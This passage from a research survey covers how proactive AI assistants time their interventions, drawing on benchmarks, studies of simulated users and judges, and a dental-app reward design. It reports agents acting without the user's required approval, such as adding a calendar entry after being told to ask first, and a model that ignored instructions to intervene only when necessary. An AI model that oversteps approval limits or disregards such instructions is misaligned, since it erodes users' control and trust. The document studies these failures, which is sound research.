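On average, one member's ideal turn matched 41% of the other members' ideal turns and fell within 76% of their windows. These figures were 31% and 68% before members saw one another's answers, so some of the agreement came from seeing them. Members sometimes disagreed because a message had two good places. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to the subject much later. The main scores therefore count a model's placement as correct if it suits any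 member of the group.

The people who wrote the messages made 384 of the judgments, and the other members made 707. The paper doesn't compare the two sets, although doing so would show whether people with something to say want to say it sooner than others want to hear it.

### Live decisions and hindsight

The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations, with and without extended reasoning where the model offered it. A language model first removed phrases from the messages that gave away where they belonged, such as "as you mentioned earlier". The models then placed the messages under three conditions:

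- **Full chat.** The model sees the whole conversation and picks one turn.
- **Five turns ahead.** The conversation appears turn by turn, but the model can see the next five turns before it decides about each one.
- **Live.** The conversation appears turn by turn, and after each turn the model answers whether to insert the message now. Its first "yes" is final.

The researchers also paid people who had not taken part in the chats to do the live task.

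| | Matched someone's ideal turn | Inside someone's window | Inside everyone's window, where one existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, full chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

With the full chat in view, models nearly always found an acceptable place for each message, so they could tell what it was about. In the live test, 46.4% of their placements came before any participant's window had opened, and only 1.0% came after every window had closed. On average, the models spoke 27% of the way through a chat, while participants placed the messages 49% of the way through. Letting the models see five more turns helped little, probably because the early live placements were about 15 turns early on average.

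Lay people were too early in 39.7% of cases. The difference from the models is smaller than it looks, because the researchers discarded people who chose the first available turns regardless of the conversation. This was reasonable quality control, but it removed the people who behaved most like an over-eager model. Lay people also earned a bonus for choosing a turn inside a window. The paper gives their number of placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, and at either size the 39.7% could be off by five to seven points by chance. Models also varied widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning matched someone's ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the lay average, while gpt-oss-120b did so 6.2% of the time.

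Part of the problem is the rule that the first "yes" is final. Suppose the window opens after 24 turns, and a model has an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" at each of those turns. The chance that it speaks too early is 1 − 0.975²⁴, or about 46%. A model could therefore answer correctly 97.5% of the time before the window opens and still be premature about as often as the models in PITCH. Real errors are not independent, but a model that has to answer "no" many times in a row still has many chances to make a mistake.

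Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, measured this effect using recordings of people following a headset's instructions for physical tasks, such as binding a notebook. They asked models once a second whether the person had finished the current step. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given video, answered 82.6% of these questions correctly. But a system that gave the next instruction at the model's first "yes" would have done so at the wrong moment in 47.9% of the steps. Waiting for two or three "yes" answers in a row can reduce these errors, but it also saves the person less time. How eager a model seems therefore depends partly on how the surrounding software uses its answers.

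### Relevance as a sufficient reason

To examine why models spoke when they did, the PITCH researchers also collected 4,349 justifications from the 13 models whose reasoning they could inspect, and had another language model sort them. In 92.8% of cases, the justification was only that the message was relevant to the conversation at that point. In another 7.0% it was that the moment was a good one, and in 0.14%, about six cases, it included the possibility of waiting for a better one.

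Relevance isn't enough, because a message that is relevant now may be more useful later. The rule p × B > C, which compares the expected benefit of speaking with the cost of interrupting, leaves this out. An assistant that can speak only once should speak now only if

p × B − C > V,

where V is the expected value of waiting.

Suppose a message about hotel prices is worth 10 points to a group that wants it, and any interruption subtracts 2 points. While the group is still choosing a city, there is a 50% chance that it wants the message, so speaking now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 points. There is a 70% chance that the group will discuss hotels later, and if it does, a 90% chance that it will want the message. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × (0.9 × 10 − 2) = 4.9 points. The assistant should wait, even though speaking now passes the simpler test of having a value above zero.

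Models probably think about waiting more often than the 0.14% figure suggests. The researchers looked only at justifications for saying "yes", and a model that considered waiting would often have said "no". The prompt also encouraged speaking by telling the model that it held information that could help the group and "would contribute" it, without mentioning that an interruption might be unwelcome. The prompt didn't explain that the same question would come again after the next turn, though a model could have guessed this. The researchers suggest testing other prompts.

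The models may also have misjudged relevance. The researchers defined the start of a participant's window as the earliest point at which the message becomes relevant. So when a model placed a message before every window opened, no participant considered it relevant yet, whatever the model's justification. For example, a travel assistant that mentions hotels as soon as someone names a city may be assuming that a message is relevant because it's on the same topic, while the people in the chat are waiting until they have a decision to make.

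### Helping students who would have succeeded

It is hard to tell whether anyone in a group chat needed a message. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using problems with known answers. In its test, INT-BENCH, a small language model plays a student and works through a problem. A larger model, which has the correct solution, plays the teacher and sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher can wait or send one message, which ends its part. The student has already finished the problem alone, so the researchers know whether it would have succeeded without help.

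Teo and colleagues ran four teacher models on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teachers intervened in 90% of cases, on average 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. For comparison, they gave 30 of the brain teasers to 50 people, who also played the teacher. Half saw the reasoning piece by piece, and the other half read all of it before deciding.

| | Models | People |
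|---|---|---|
| Intervened, seeing the reasoning piece by piece | 94% | 74% |
| Average point of intervention | 24% of the way | 74% of the way |
| Intervened when the student would have succeeded | 72% | 37% |
| The same, after seeing all the reasoning and the result | 0% | 40% |

The student would have solved only six of these 30 puzzles alone, so the last two rows are based on few cases. Results on the full set of problems were similar for some models. When the student would have succeeded, GPT-5.2 intervened 98% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B every time. Gemini 3 Flash intervened much less often in mathematics (13%) and on brain teasers (26%), but its rate was 74% in code debugging.

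GPT-5.2 usually intervened at the first opportunity. In code debugging, it nearly always intervened after the first 50 characters. When the researchers showed it 300 characters at a time, it intervened after the first 300. In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 pointed out that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" when the student's first sentence had only reached the middle of that word.

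Teo and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to intervene only "if truly necessary", and in another version to let the student reason independently. It still intervened every time, and just as early as without these instructions. They tried the instructions on only one model and only in code debugging, so another model might have responded better.

Early help was sometimes reasonable. The student solved 14% of the full set of brain teasers alone, so a teacher who stepped in at once would usually be right that it needed help. The prompt also called for effective and efficient teaching, which favours speed. Across all the problems, 25.5% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. But the interventions did not make the student reliably better at similar new problems. On the 30 puzzles, the models also revealed the full solution more often than people did (14.2% of messages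 compared with 5.4%).

Models that could see all the reasoning and the result almost never interrupted a student who had succeeded. Seeing the same information hardly changed people's behaviour. Some of their messages praised the student, and others corrected a mistake that didn't affect the answer. A student might welcome that praise or find it patronising, but INT-BENCH can't show which because its student is a program with no feelings about being interrupted.

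### When people turn to AI themselves

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's timing with the moments when people seek help. Volunteers, mostly students, let software capture their screens every second while they worked. The researchers divided more than 500 hours of activity into 28,528 events, 7,222 of which involved an AI system.

People used AI in bursts, with many interactions close together and then long gaps. Tang and colleagues measured this with a burstiness score:

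B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between interactions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If every gap is ten minutes, σ is zero and B is −1. If interactions happen at random times, B is near 0. Nine gaps of one minute and one of 91 minutes also average ten minutes, but σ is about 28 and B is about 0.48.

The volunteers scored 0.787. A language model deciding whether to interact at the same candidate times scored 0.166. These scores mean that the standard deviation of people's gaps between interactions was more than eight times the average gap, while the model's was only 1.4 times, close to what randomly chosen times would produce.

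The score measures only how interactions are spaced. A model that copied people's bursts exactly but started each one an hour late would also score about 0.787. People's bursts may come partly from one question to a chatbot leading to another. An assistant that started each conversation at the right time could have a much lower score and still be welcome.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of over-eagerness. The researchers showed models moments when people had turned to AI and similar moments when they had not, and asked whether the user needed help. GPT-4o-mini, answering directly, answered "yes" for 96.2% of the moments when people had turned to AI, but only 52.7% of its "yes" answers were correct. Its overall accuracy implies that it answered "yes" about nine times out of ten, although people had turned to AI in only half of the moments. The other models' "yes" answers were correct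 51% to 61% of the time.

Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes made it see a need for help where there was none. In one example, a user had several browser tabs open, and the model at first correctly answered that no help was needed. When it reasoned at length, it answered that help was needed because so many tabs might mean information overload. The same instruction made Qwen3-VL-8B far too cautious. It recognised only 17.1% of the moments when people had sought help, down from 94.4%.

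A model could score perfectly in this experiment and still offer help at the wrong times. People who open a chatbot have asked for help, and the same help might feel more threatening if it were unrequested, as it did for the workers in Harari and Amir's study. The recordings also can't show the moments when someone would have welcomed an offer but never thought to ask.

### Models that speak too little

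Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, also found that models intervened too readily. They showed discussion excerpts to experts in computational social science and to six open-source models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The experts usually preferred to stay out. In *SoCRATES* (2026), which tests models as mediators in disputes, two models spoke about twice as often as the best mediators. This raised their ratings for timeliness but did not bring the parties closer to agreement.

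But some models speak too rarely. *Speak for Me* (2026) tested systems that take part in a meeting on a person's behalf. Across 137 meetings, a model working only from a prompt and the transcript had an intervention rate of 48.6%, compared with 97.5% for a system designed for the task. Training can also make a model speak too little. In *When2Speak* (2026), Nama, Mendi and colleagues trained models on examples of when to speak in group conversations, and the models then missed about half of the interventions they should have made.

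*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models that can listen and talk at once. The models heard 40 short monologues on everyday topics, in versions that differed by one sentence. That sentence was harmless, contained a false claim, or described something dangerous that the speaker was about to do. The model Moshi began speaking within four seconds of the harmless sentence 7% of the time, compared with 8% for the false claim and 10% for the danger. Inviting it to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong or unsafe made little difference.

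Silence had a much larger effect on another model, PersonaPlex, which began speaking after 10% of the harmless sentences, but after 83% when the speaker then paused for a second and a half. Even when Moshi and PersonaPlex had ten seconds to reply, at most 15% of their replies to a false claim questioned it, and at most 7% of their replies to a danger gave a warning. These models mostly respond to questions and pauses, and may not have detected the danger at all, so their silence does not come from weighing the speaker's feelings against the benefit of a warning.

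### What early speech reveals about estimated cost

A model may interrupt early because it didn't consider waiting or because its prompt encouraged it to speak, so early interruptions don't necessarily show that it rates them as barely disruptive.

In the hotel example, a model that estimated exactly how intrusive an interruption would feel but didn't consider waiting would speak too early. A model that considered waiting but wrongly rated the interruption as not at all intrusive would still wait, because it would value speaking now at 5 and waiting at 6.3. A model's timing alone therefore doesn't show whether it has correctly estimated how intrusive an interruption feels.

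INT-BENCH can be used to estimate roughly, from a model's behaviour, how much weight it gives to the harm of interrupting. In mathematics, the student failed about 30% of the problems when working alone, and GPT-OSS-120B intervened on every problem, almost at once. If the model's estimate of the chance that the student needed help was 30%, then by Horvitz's break-even rule intervening made sense if an unneeded interruption did less than about 43% as much harm as needed help did good. Many human teachers would accept that an unneeded hint does less than half as much harm as a needed one does good. But if the model's estimate was close to 100%, it could have given much more weight to the harm of interrupting and still intervened.

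The models' restraint when they have full information also does not show that they take a student's annoyance into account. If the student has already succeeded, help with the answer has no benefit, so even a tiny downside is a reason to stay quiet.

None of these tests asked a model to predict how a recipient would react. Researchers could add this to PITCH by asking the model, after each turn, how likely each group member would be to accept the message at that point, then comparing its answers with the windows the members marked. This would show whether the model's estimates of acceptable timing were well calibrated. If they were and it still spoke too early, the fault would lie in how it decided to act. *PRISM* (2026) describes an assistant that already estimates the chance that a user will accept help separately from the chance that they need it, but its evaluation relies on AI judges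 instead of users.

Even this version of PITCH would not measure how much a badly timed message bothers people, because the participants marked windows on a finished transcript and no AI had interrupted them. Someone might not mind a message that comes ten turns early but be furious about one that comes two turns early, in the middle of an argument. To measure this, researchers would have to let a model interrupt real conversations, record before each message how much it predicts people will mind, and ask them afterwards how much they did.

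## Automated judges and simulated users in place of real recipients

Many tests of AI assistants use language models in place of people. A simulated user plays the person receiving the help, and an automated judge scores the result. Chen (2026) explains in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that developers work this way because people are expensive, slow and hard to standardise. One test from September 2026 ran 2,070 simulated projects of seven to ten days each, which would have taken human volunteers at least 14,000 days.

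A simulated user that objects to too few messages can lead a developer to choose the wrong assistant. Suppose a welcome message earns one point and an unwelcome one loses two. Assistant A sends ten messages a day, of which people would find six welcome and four unwelcome, so it should score 6 − 8 = −2. Assistant B sends five, of which people would find four welcome and one unwelcome, so it should score 4 − 2 = 2. If the simulated user rates only half as many messages unwelcome as people would, and the rest welcome, A scores 8 − 4 = 4 and B scores 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The developer picks A and can't detect the mistake from these scores alone.

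A judge that overlooks people's irritation has the same effect. Comparing the judge with the simulated user won't reveal the error if both are too tolerant, which is quite likely when developers have trained both models to be helpful and polite.

### Proactivity-Gym

The test with 2,070 runs is Proactivity-Gym, which Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built to study agents that work unasked. It has ten scenarios, such as planning a trip or buying a monitor. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they let the agent do without approval. The test produces four scores:

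- **Task quality** (0 to 100) covers whether the agent noticed what the user needed and did the work correctly.
- **Timing** is the percentage of runs in which the agent dealt with an urgent task and explicitly postponed a competing one.
- **Depth agreement** is the percentage of tasks in which the agent went as far as the user wanted. It could prepare material privately, suggest something for approval, or act without asking.
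- **Judged trust** (1 to 5) is the average rating by two language models of five aspects of trust, such as reliability and competence.

In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should notice that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. One version of Jordan wants to approve even a saved shopping plan, another wants to approve only the purchase, and a third lets the agent spend the full £160. The next morning Jordan has 20 minutes free, which isn't enough time to both review the purchase and discuss the warranty. Orders close at noon and the warranty can wait 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase and postpone the warranty.

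Fixed rules decide whether the simulated user approves, refuses or postpones a request, and a language model only words the reply. This prevents an overly agreeable model from granting permission. But it also means the researchers set the user's patience when they wrote the rules.

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions). Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 for task quality, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for depth agreement. Every other model averaged below 20% for timing and between 39% and 51% for depth agreement.

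The timing scores understate how well the agents did. Across all 23 combinations, agents chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other task only 11% of the time. An agent that handled the purchase and left the warranty for later without saying so got no credit, though many users would be happy with that.

### What the automated judges overlooked

The judges' trust ratings rose with task quality (r = 0.70), which can account for about 49% of their variation, but had little to do with depth agreement (r = 0.23), which can account for about 5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 4.60 out of 5 for competence and 4.72 for being understandable, although it went too far or not far enough in nearly half of its tasks. Oh and colleagues conclude that the judges are fairly tolerant of agents that ignore the user's wishes about approval.

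The two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, largely agreed, and their trust ratings correlated at 0.89 across runs. But both judges could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that the ratings are accurate.

Some of the link with task quality is by design, since competence is one of the five aspects of trust. The low figure for depth agreement also combines two failures, acting without permission and failing to act when the user has already given it. The second was common, as agents never made a valid attempt to act in 77% of the tasks that users had fully delegated. Users may not mind this much, in which case the judges were right to be lenient about it.

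In the human part of the study, Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals who knew language models well to choose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that respected those wishes but left something out. Participants chose the respectful agent 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve everything, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated the job. Most preferred a needless question to incomplete work, but they were much less forgiving of an agent that acted without permission.

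### How one unapproved action affected trust

Participants also read four logs, each covering a week of an agent's work, and rated their trust in the agent after days 2, 4 and 7. In one example, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards. The slot is free and the details are correct.

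When an agent that had respected the user's wishes about approval stopped doing so, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on the five-point scale. When an agent went back to respecting them, trust rose by only 1.27. In the sequence where an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action 4.71 for appropriateness. One participant wrote that after a single wrong action, an agent has to behave well "for a long time" to recover trust.

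This suggests that an unapproved action makes later interventions less welcome, even when they are faultless. An assistant that estimates separately how unwelcome each action will be would miss this effect.

But the participants read about these weeks in a questionnaire that took 40 to 60 minutes in total, instead of living through them. In the calendar example, the user repeats the instruction the day before the agent breaks it, and the questionnaire reminds participants of their earlier rating. Both make the breach hard to overlook. In real life, a busy person might hardly notice a correct calendar entry, or might be much angrier than the participants were because it was their own calendar.

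The contrast between people and automated judges is also less clear because they rated different material. The participants rated four logs that contained only correct work, so their ratings could change mainly with the agent's conduct. The judges rated real runs in which the quality of the work varied widely. Researchers could test whether the judges overlook unapproved actions by having them rate the participants' four logs.

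Participants also cared about timing. They accepted correct help that competed with their current task 26.7% of the time, but accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though the overnight help needed corrections. When immediate help would take ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% still preferred the overnight version. A judge that considered only the quality of the work would favour the correct help that most participants turned down.

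### Putting a price on questions

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, got better results from an automated judge by giving it a narrower job. They studied customer-service agents that can ask the user questions, and used a language model to rate how demanding each question was. Their formula for what they call user-attention cost is

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

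Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is, from 0 to 10. A question is worthwhile if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can get it from the user. Every question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units, and a conversation's cost is the sum of its questions' costs.

A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value carries a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the agent then asks for an order number the user has already given, the question is very clear (r = 18) but nearly worthless (v = 1), so its penalty is 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units. Two such questions total 4 units, slightly more than three clear and useful ones at 1.3 units each. Counting only the number of questions would penalize the three useful ones more.

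To check the formula, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one in each. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators agreed with the formula 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value rating, which matched their choices 73.6% of the time by itself, so the annotators were tired mostly by pointless questions. The readability rating alone matched only 57.3% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

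The 75% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the formula works, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs whose calculated costs differed by at least half a unit. With 60 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 85%.

A more serious limitation is that a language model played the customer in these conversations instead of a human. The annotators, who read the transcripts afterwards, could recognise a pointless question but didn't have to stop what they were doing to answer it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore doesn't measure the burden on someone actually using the agent.

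### What a limit on questions saves

Zhang and colleagues then limited how many optional questions an agent could ask in each conversation. Without a limit, the eight models they tested asked 2.84 on average.

| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
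| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because agents can do much of each task without asking anything. On a 100-point scale, they averaged 49.4 with unlimited questions and about 35.4 with none, a difference of about 14 points. Limiting them to one question lowered the average by 7.1 points, which is a small share of the total score but half of the benefit of asking.

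Zhang and colleagues found that a firm limit worked much better than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the cost by only 16%.

The savings also depend on which questions count. The limit did not apply to requests that company policy required, such as proving one's identity, and agents made more than three of these per conversation. If each counts as one unit, the savings fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. A customer may find proving their identity just as tedious as answering an optional question.

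The formula also doesn't count questions that an agent should have asked but didn't. In a shopping test, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of what the customer wanted. A version of the agent that reviewed each question before asking it sometimes dropped useful ones, because it mistook the sizes listed on a product page for the customer's preference. The questions it did ask still got good ratings for value.

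The choice of judge also affects the results. On held-out examples, the main judge agreed with annotators about a question's value 90% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. A judge from another company agreed with them only 77% of the time. In a sample that both judges rated, reviewing questions improved their value by 3.5 points out of 100 in the main judge's ratings. The improvement in the other judge's ratings was 0.7 points, which could have been due to chance. These differences show that a developer can't swap judges without checking the new one against people. They don't show that one company's models are better at this, because Zhang and colleagues had developed their instructions using the main judge.

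Changing the simulated customer can reverse a result. With GPT-6-Astra and a limit of one question, reviewing questions raised the task score by 11.7 points when the customer revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when the customer followed the test's original instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't know which customer is more realistic.

### How simulated users differ from people

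*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) directly compared simulated users with people. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent.

The simulated users were wordier and more polite than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated users also gave more information at the start. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one person replied with just the name and the number. Given the same task, GPT-4o replied in full sentences and said it didn't have the order number. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to complain or bluntly repeat themselves, while simulated users politely suggested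 something else.

Simulated customers make an agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues also compared people's ratings of the conversations with those of a language model, GPT-5.1. The model gave higher ratings than people did on whether the agent seemed human and whether the customer would use it again.

The people in that study were paid to play a part, so they had no reason to walk away. Chen examined what happens when people do walk away, using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with the customer's actual message.

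The simulated messages showed about the right level of interest for customers who eventually paid, but too much for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted the agent in 25.1% of the sampled messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. Real people wrote that they were busy and then stopped replying, whereas simulated ones asked about the price.

This is a particular problem when testing proactive assistants, because people who find an assistant intrusive often ignore it or switch it off. If the simulated user keeps chatting instead, the developer will conclude that the extra messages did no harm.

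Simulated users can also push back more often than real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) compared real and simulated replies at points where ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's opinion. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

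Huang's result shows that a simulated user needs to object about as often as people do and respond to the same factors. Suppose people object to 10% of messages when an assistant sends two a day and to 40% when it sends twenty. A simulated user that objects to 25% in both cases has the right average but is useless for deciding how many messages to send.

Better instructions have not solved the problem so far. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user to reveal information gradually and get frustrated at errors, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Chen told a simulated user it could lose interest, which made it less keen in general but too reluctant when playing customers who went on to buy. Huang showed real users' replies to a simulated user, which brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but its pushback still did not depend on what the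 assistant had done. Changing the model may help more. In Huang's study, simulated users based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as strongly as people did, though they pushed back far too often overall.

### A direct test of calibration

Even a small study with real users can reveal problems that an automated judge would miss. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI helper, and four complained that it interrupted them. One disliked getting feedback after every change "even though you haven't finished your updates". The complaints were rarely about the advice itself, so a judge that rated only the advice would have found little wrong.

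A test of whether an assistant can predict such reactions could work like this:

1. Whenever the assistant has something it might say or do, it first records the chance that the recipient will find it unwelcome. The recipient doesn't see this forecast.
2. The assistant decides whether it would go ahead. A random draw then overrules some of these decisions, so that it withholds a few messages it would have sent and delivers a few it would have held back.
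3. Soon after a delivery, the recipient answers one question: "Would you rather not have received this?" The assistant makes its forecasts about the answer to exactly this question.
4. Researchers compare the forecasts with the answers, using calibration, ranking and the Brier score.

This question also interrupts people, so the software should ask it after only a random share of deliveries. Recipients should know that their answers go to the researchers and won't offend the assistant or change its behaviour during the test. Otherwise some will soften their answers to be polite, and others will use their answers to try to train the assistant.

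The random draw matters because an assistant normally sends only the messages it expects people to welcome. Without the draw, nobody would learn whether its worst forecasts were right. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions the assistant has something to say. It would send 300 messages, each with a forecast of 10% unwelcome, and hold back 700, each with a forecast of 70%. The draw delivers 90% of the first group and 10% of the second:

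| Assistant's decision | Forecast | Delivered | Unwelcome | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 10% | 270 | 54 | 20% |
| Hold back | 70% | 70 | 21 | 30% |

The assistant seems a little too optimistic if judged only by the messages it sent. Its Brier score on those is 0.17, almost as good as the 0.16 it would get by always forecasting 20%. Its error is much larger on the messages it held back, since people would have welcomed 70% of them. When the two groups are weighted by their original sizes, the assistant scores 0.31, worse than the 0.20 it would get by always forecasting the overall average of 27%. It ranks the two groups correctly but greatly exaggerates the difference between them, so it withholds a lot of help that people want.

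The average forecast is one of several simple baselines the assistant should have to beat. Another uses each recipient's own record, so if someone disliked a third of last week's messages, it predicts a 33% chance that they will dislike each of this week's. A third baseline could use only the time of day and the number of messages already sent. An assistant that can't beat these has at best learned about people's general tolerance, without learning anything useful about the particular message it is about to send.

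### Different recipients and later weeks

If an assistant forecasts a 30% chance of dislike for every message, but beginners dislike 10% of messages and experts dislike 50%, its forecast is right on average for an equal mix of the two and wrong for both groups. Researchers should therefore score forecasts separately for different types of recipient, such as those with more or less experience. In a study of *Pro²Assist* (2026), which guides people through physical tasks, 95% of participants found the timing acceptable or better, but one who already knew the task disliked waiting for instructions on a simple step. Researchers should also separate people who chose the assistant from people whose employer or family chose it for them.

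The test should also last for weeks, because a message that is welcome on the first day may be tiresome on the thirtieth. An assistant that always forecasts a 20% chance that the recipient will dislike a message might be right in the first week and far too low by the sixth. People who switch the assistant off drop out of the ratings, as they drop out of opening rates. Researchers could calculate the later results twice, first leaving these people out and then assuming that they would have disliked every further message. If the two results are far apart, the assistant's good score depends on excluding the people who switched it off.

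Ratings of single messages will also miss burdens that people no longer notice. The random draw could therefore sometimes withhold all messages for a day, and recipients could rate each day in the evening, as participants did in the notification experiment by Fitz and colleagues. If recipients rate days without messages higher, the messages are more burdensome than the ratings of single messages suggest. The same comparison would show whether people missed anything useful.

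With 100 answers in a group, an actual rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points. The test would have 30 groups (five levels of forecast, three types of recipient and two periods), so it would need at least 3,000 answers. About 215 people could provide them by answering once a day during the first and last weeks. In practice the test would need more people, because several answers from one person are less informative than the same number from different people, and the answers won't divide evenly between the groups.

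Such a test shouldn't randomly withhold hospital alarms or crisis messages, or send strangers who never agreed to take part emails that the assistant predicts they will hate. It suits everyday suggestions, questions and reminders, where a mistake does little harm. In the example above, the test would send recipients 21 unwelcome messages that the assistant would otherwise have held back.

An assistant could score well on calibration and still not be worth having. If it sent only insults and always forecast a 100% chance that they would be unwelcome, it could be perfectly calibrated. Researchers would have to report how much the assistant helped as well as how well it predicted people's reactions.

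### How close published tests come

No published test appears to score a model's predictions of how unwelcome an interruption will be against reports from the people it has just interrupted, though some come close. *HALO* (2026) uses human judgments of when and how an agent should step in, but it relies on constructed scenarios and leaves out users' responses and the effect of repeated interventions. In PITCH, people judged the timing only after their chats had ended.

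In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) survey the field and recommend several parts of the test described here, including the Brier score, calibration curves and evidence of what would have happened without the intervention. They also warn that acceptance rates alone can't show an assistant's value. But they propose scoring the predicted probability that the user needs help, and people who need help can still resent the offer.

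Researchers could start by adding forecasts to an existing study design. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent asked too many clarifying questions, too few or about the right number, and how much effort it took to answer them. If the agent had first recorded how likely each participant was to choose "too many", the survey would have provided a first check of its calibration, though only for people playing a part in a single conversation.

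## Training systems on the felt cost of their interventions

A system needs training examples that record how much each message bothered its recipient before it can learn to predict how unwelcome its messages are. Health apps are a good place to look for such examples because some already learn from experience when to send a prompt.

### Randomising each prompt

In an ordinary trial of a reminder app, some people are randomly assigned to get reminders and others to get none. In a micro-randomised trial, each person is randomly assigned to get a reminder or not at many different moments, so the same person provides many comparisons.

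Suppose someone brushes their teeth on 60% of the evenings when an app prompts them and on 50% of the others. Late nights and holidays should be equally common in both groups, so the ten-point difference is the effect of the prompt, apart from chance variation. The same records can show whether prompts work better in the morning, or less well after a week with many prompts.

Oralytics is an app of this kind for people at risk of dental disease, who also get an electric toothbrush that records how they brush. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days, with one decision every morning and one every evening, or 140 per patient.

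The app decided at random whether to send a prompt, with odds set by a learning algorithm. The algorithm used four facts: whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that time, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The higher the estimated chance that a prompt would help, the more likely the app was to send one. Every Sunday the algorithm updated its estimates using everyone's data.

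### A price in seconds of brushing

The algorithm tries to earn as much reward as possible. The formula comes from Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

Brushing quality is the number of seconds the person brushes, minus the seconds in which they press too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost is zero if the app stays silent. If it sends a prompt, the cost depends on two averages over the past week, both of which give more weight to recent sessions:

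| Share of recent decisions that led to a prompt | Deduction if recent quality averages 111 or less | Deduction if it averages more than 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 200 |

The limit is lower for people who already brush well because the team believed that prompts would annoy them sooner. With a deduction of 100, a prompt is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds of good brushing, which it could do mainly by getting someone to brush when they would otherwise have skipped it. A deduction of 200 exceeds the highest possible score, so no benefit could outweigh it.

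The research team chose the thresholds of 50% and 80% by judgment, and took the figure of 111 from the median brushing time in an earlier study. They chose the sizes of the deductions by simulating the trial, using brushing records from 13 people. None of these people had received messages, so the team had to assume how much a prompt would help and how quickly people would tire of prompts. They tried many combinations of deductions, and using no deductions led to the worst brushing in every version of the simulation. They planned to use 100 for both deductions, subject to further data. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives a formula of the same form for the trial itself.

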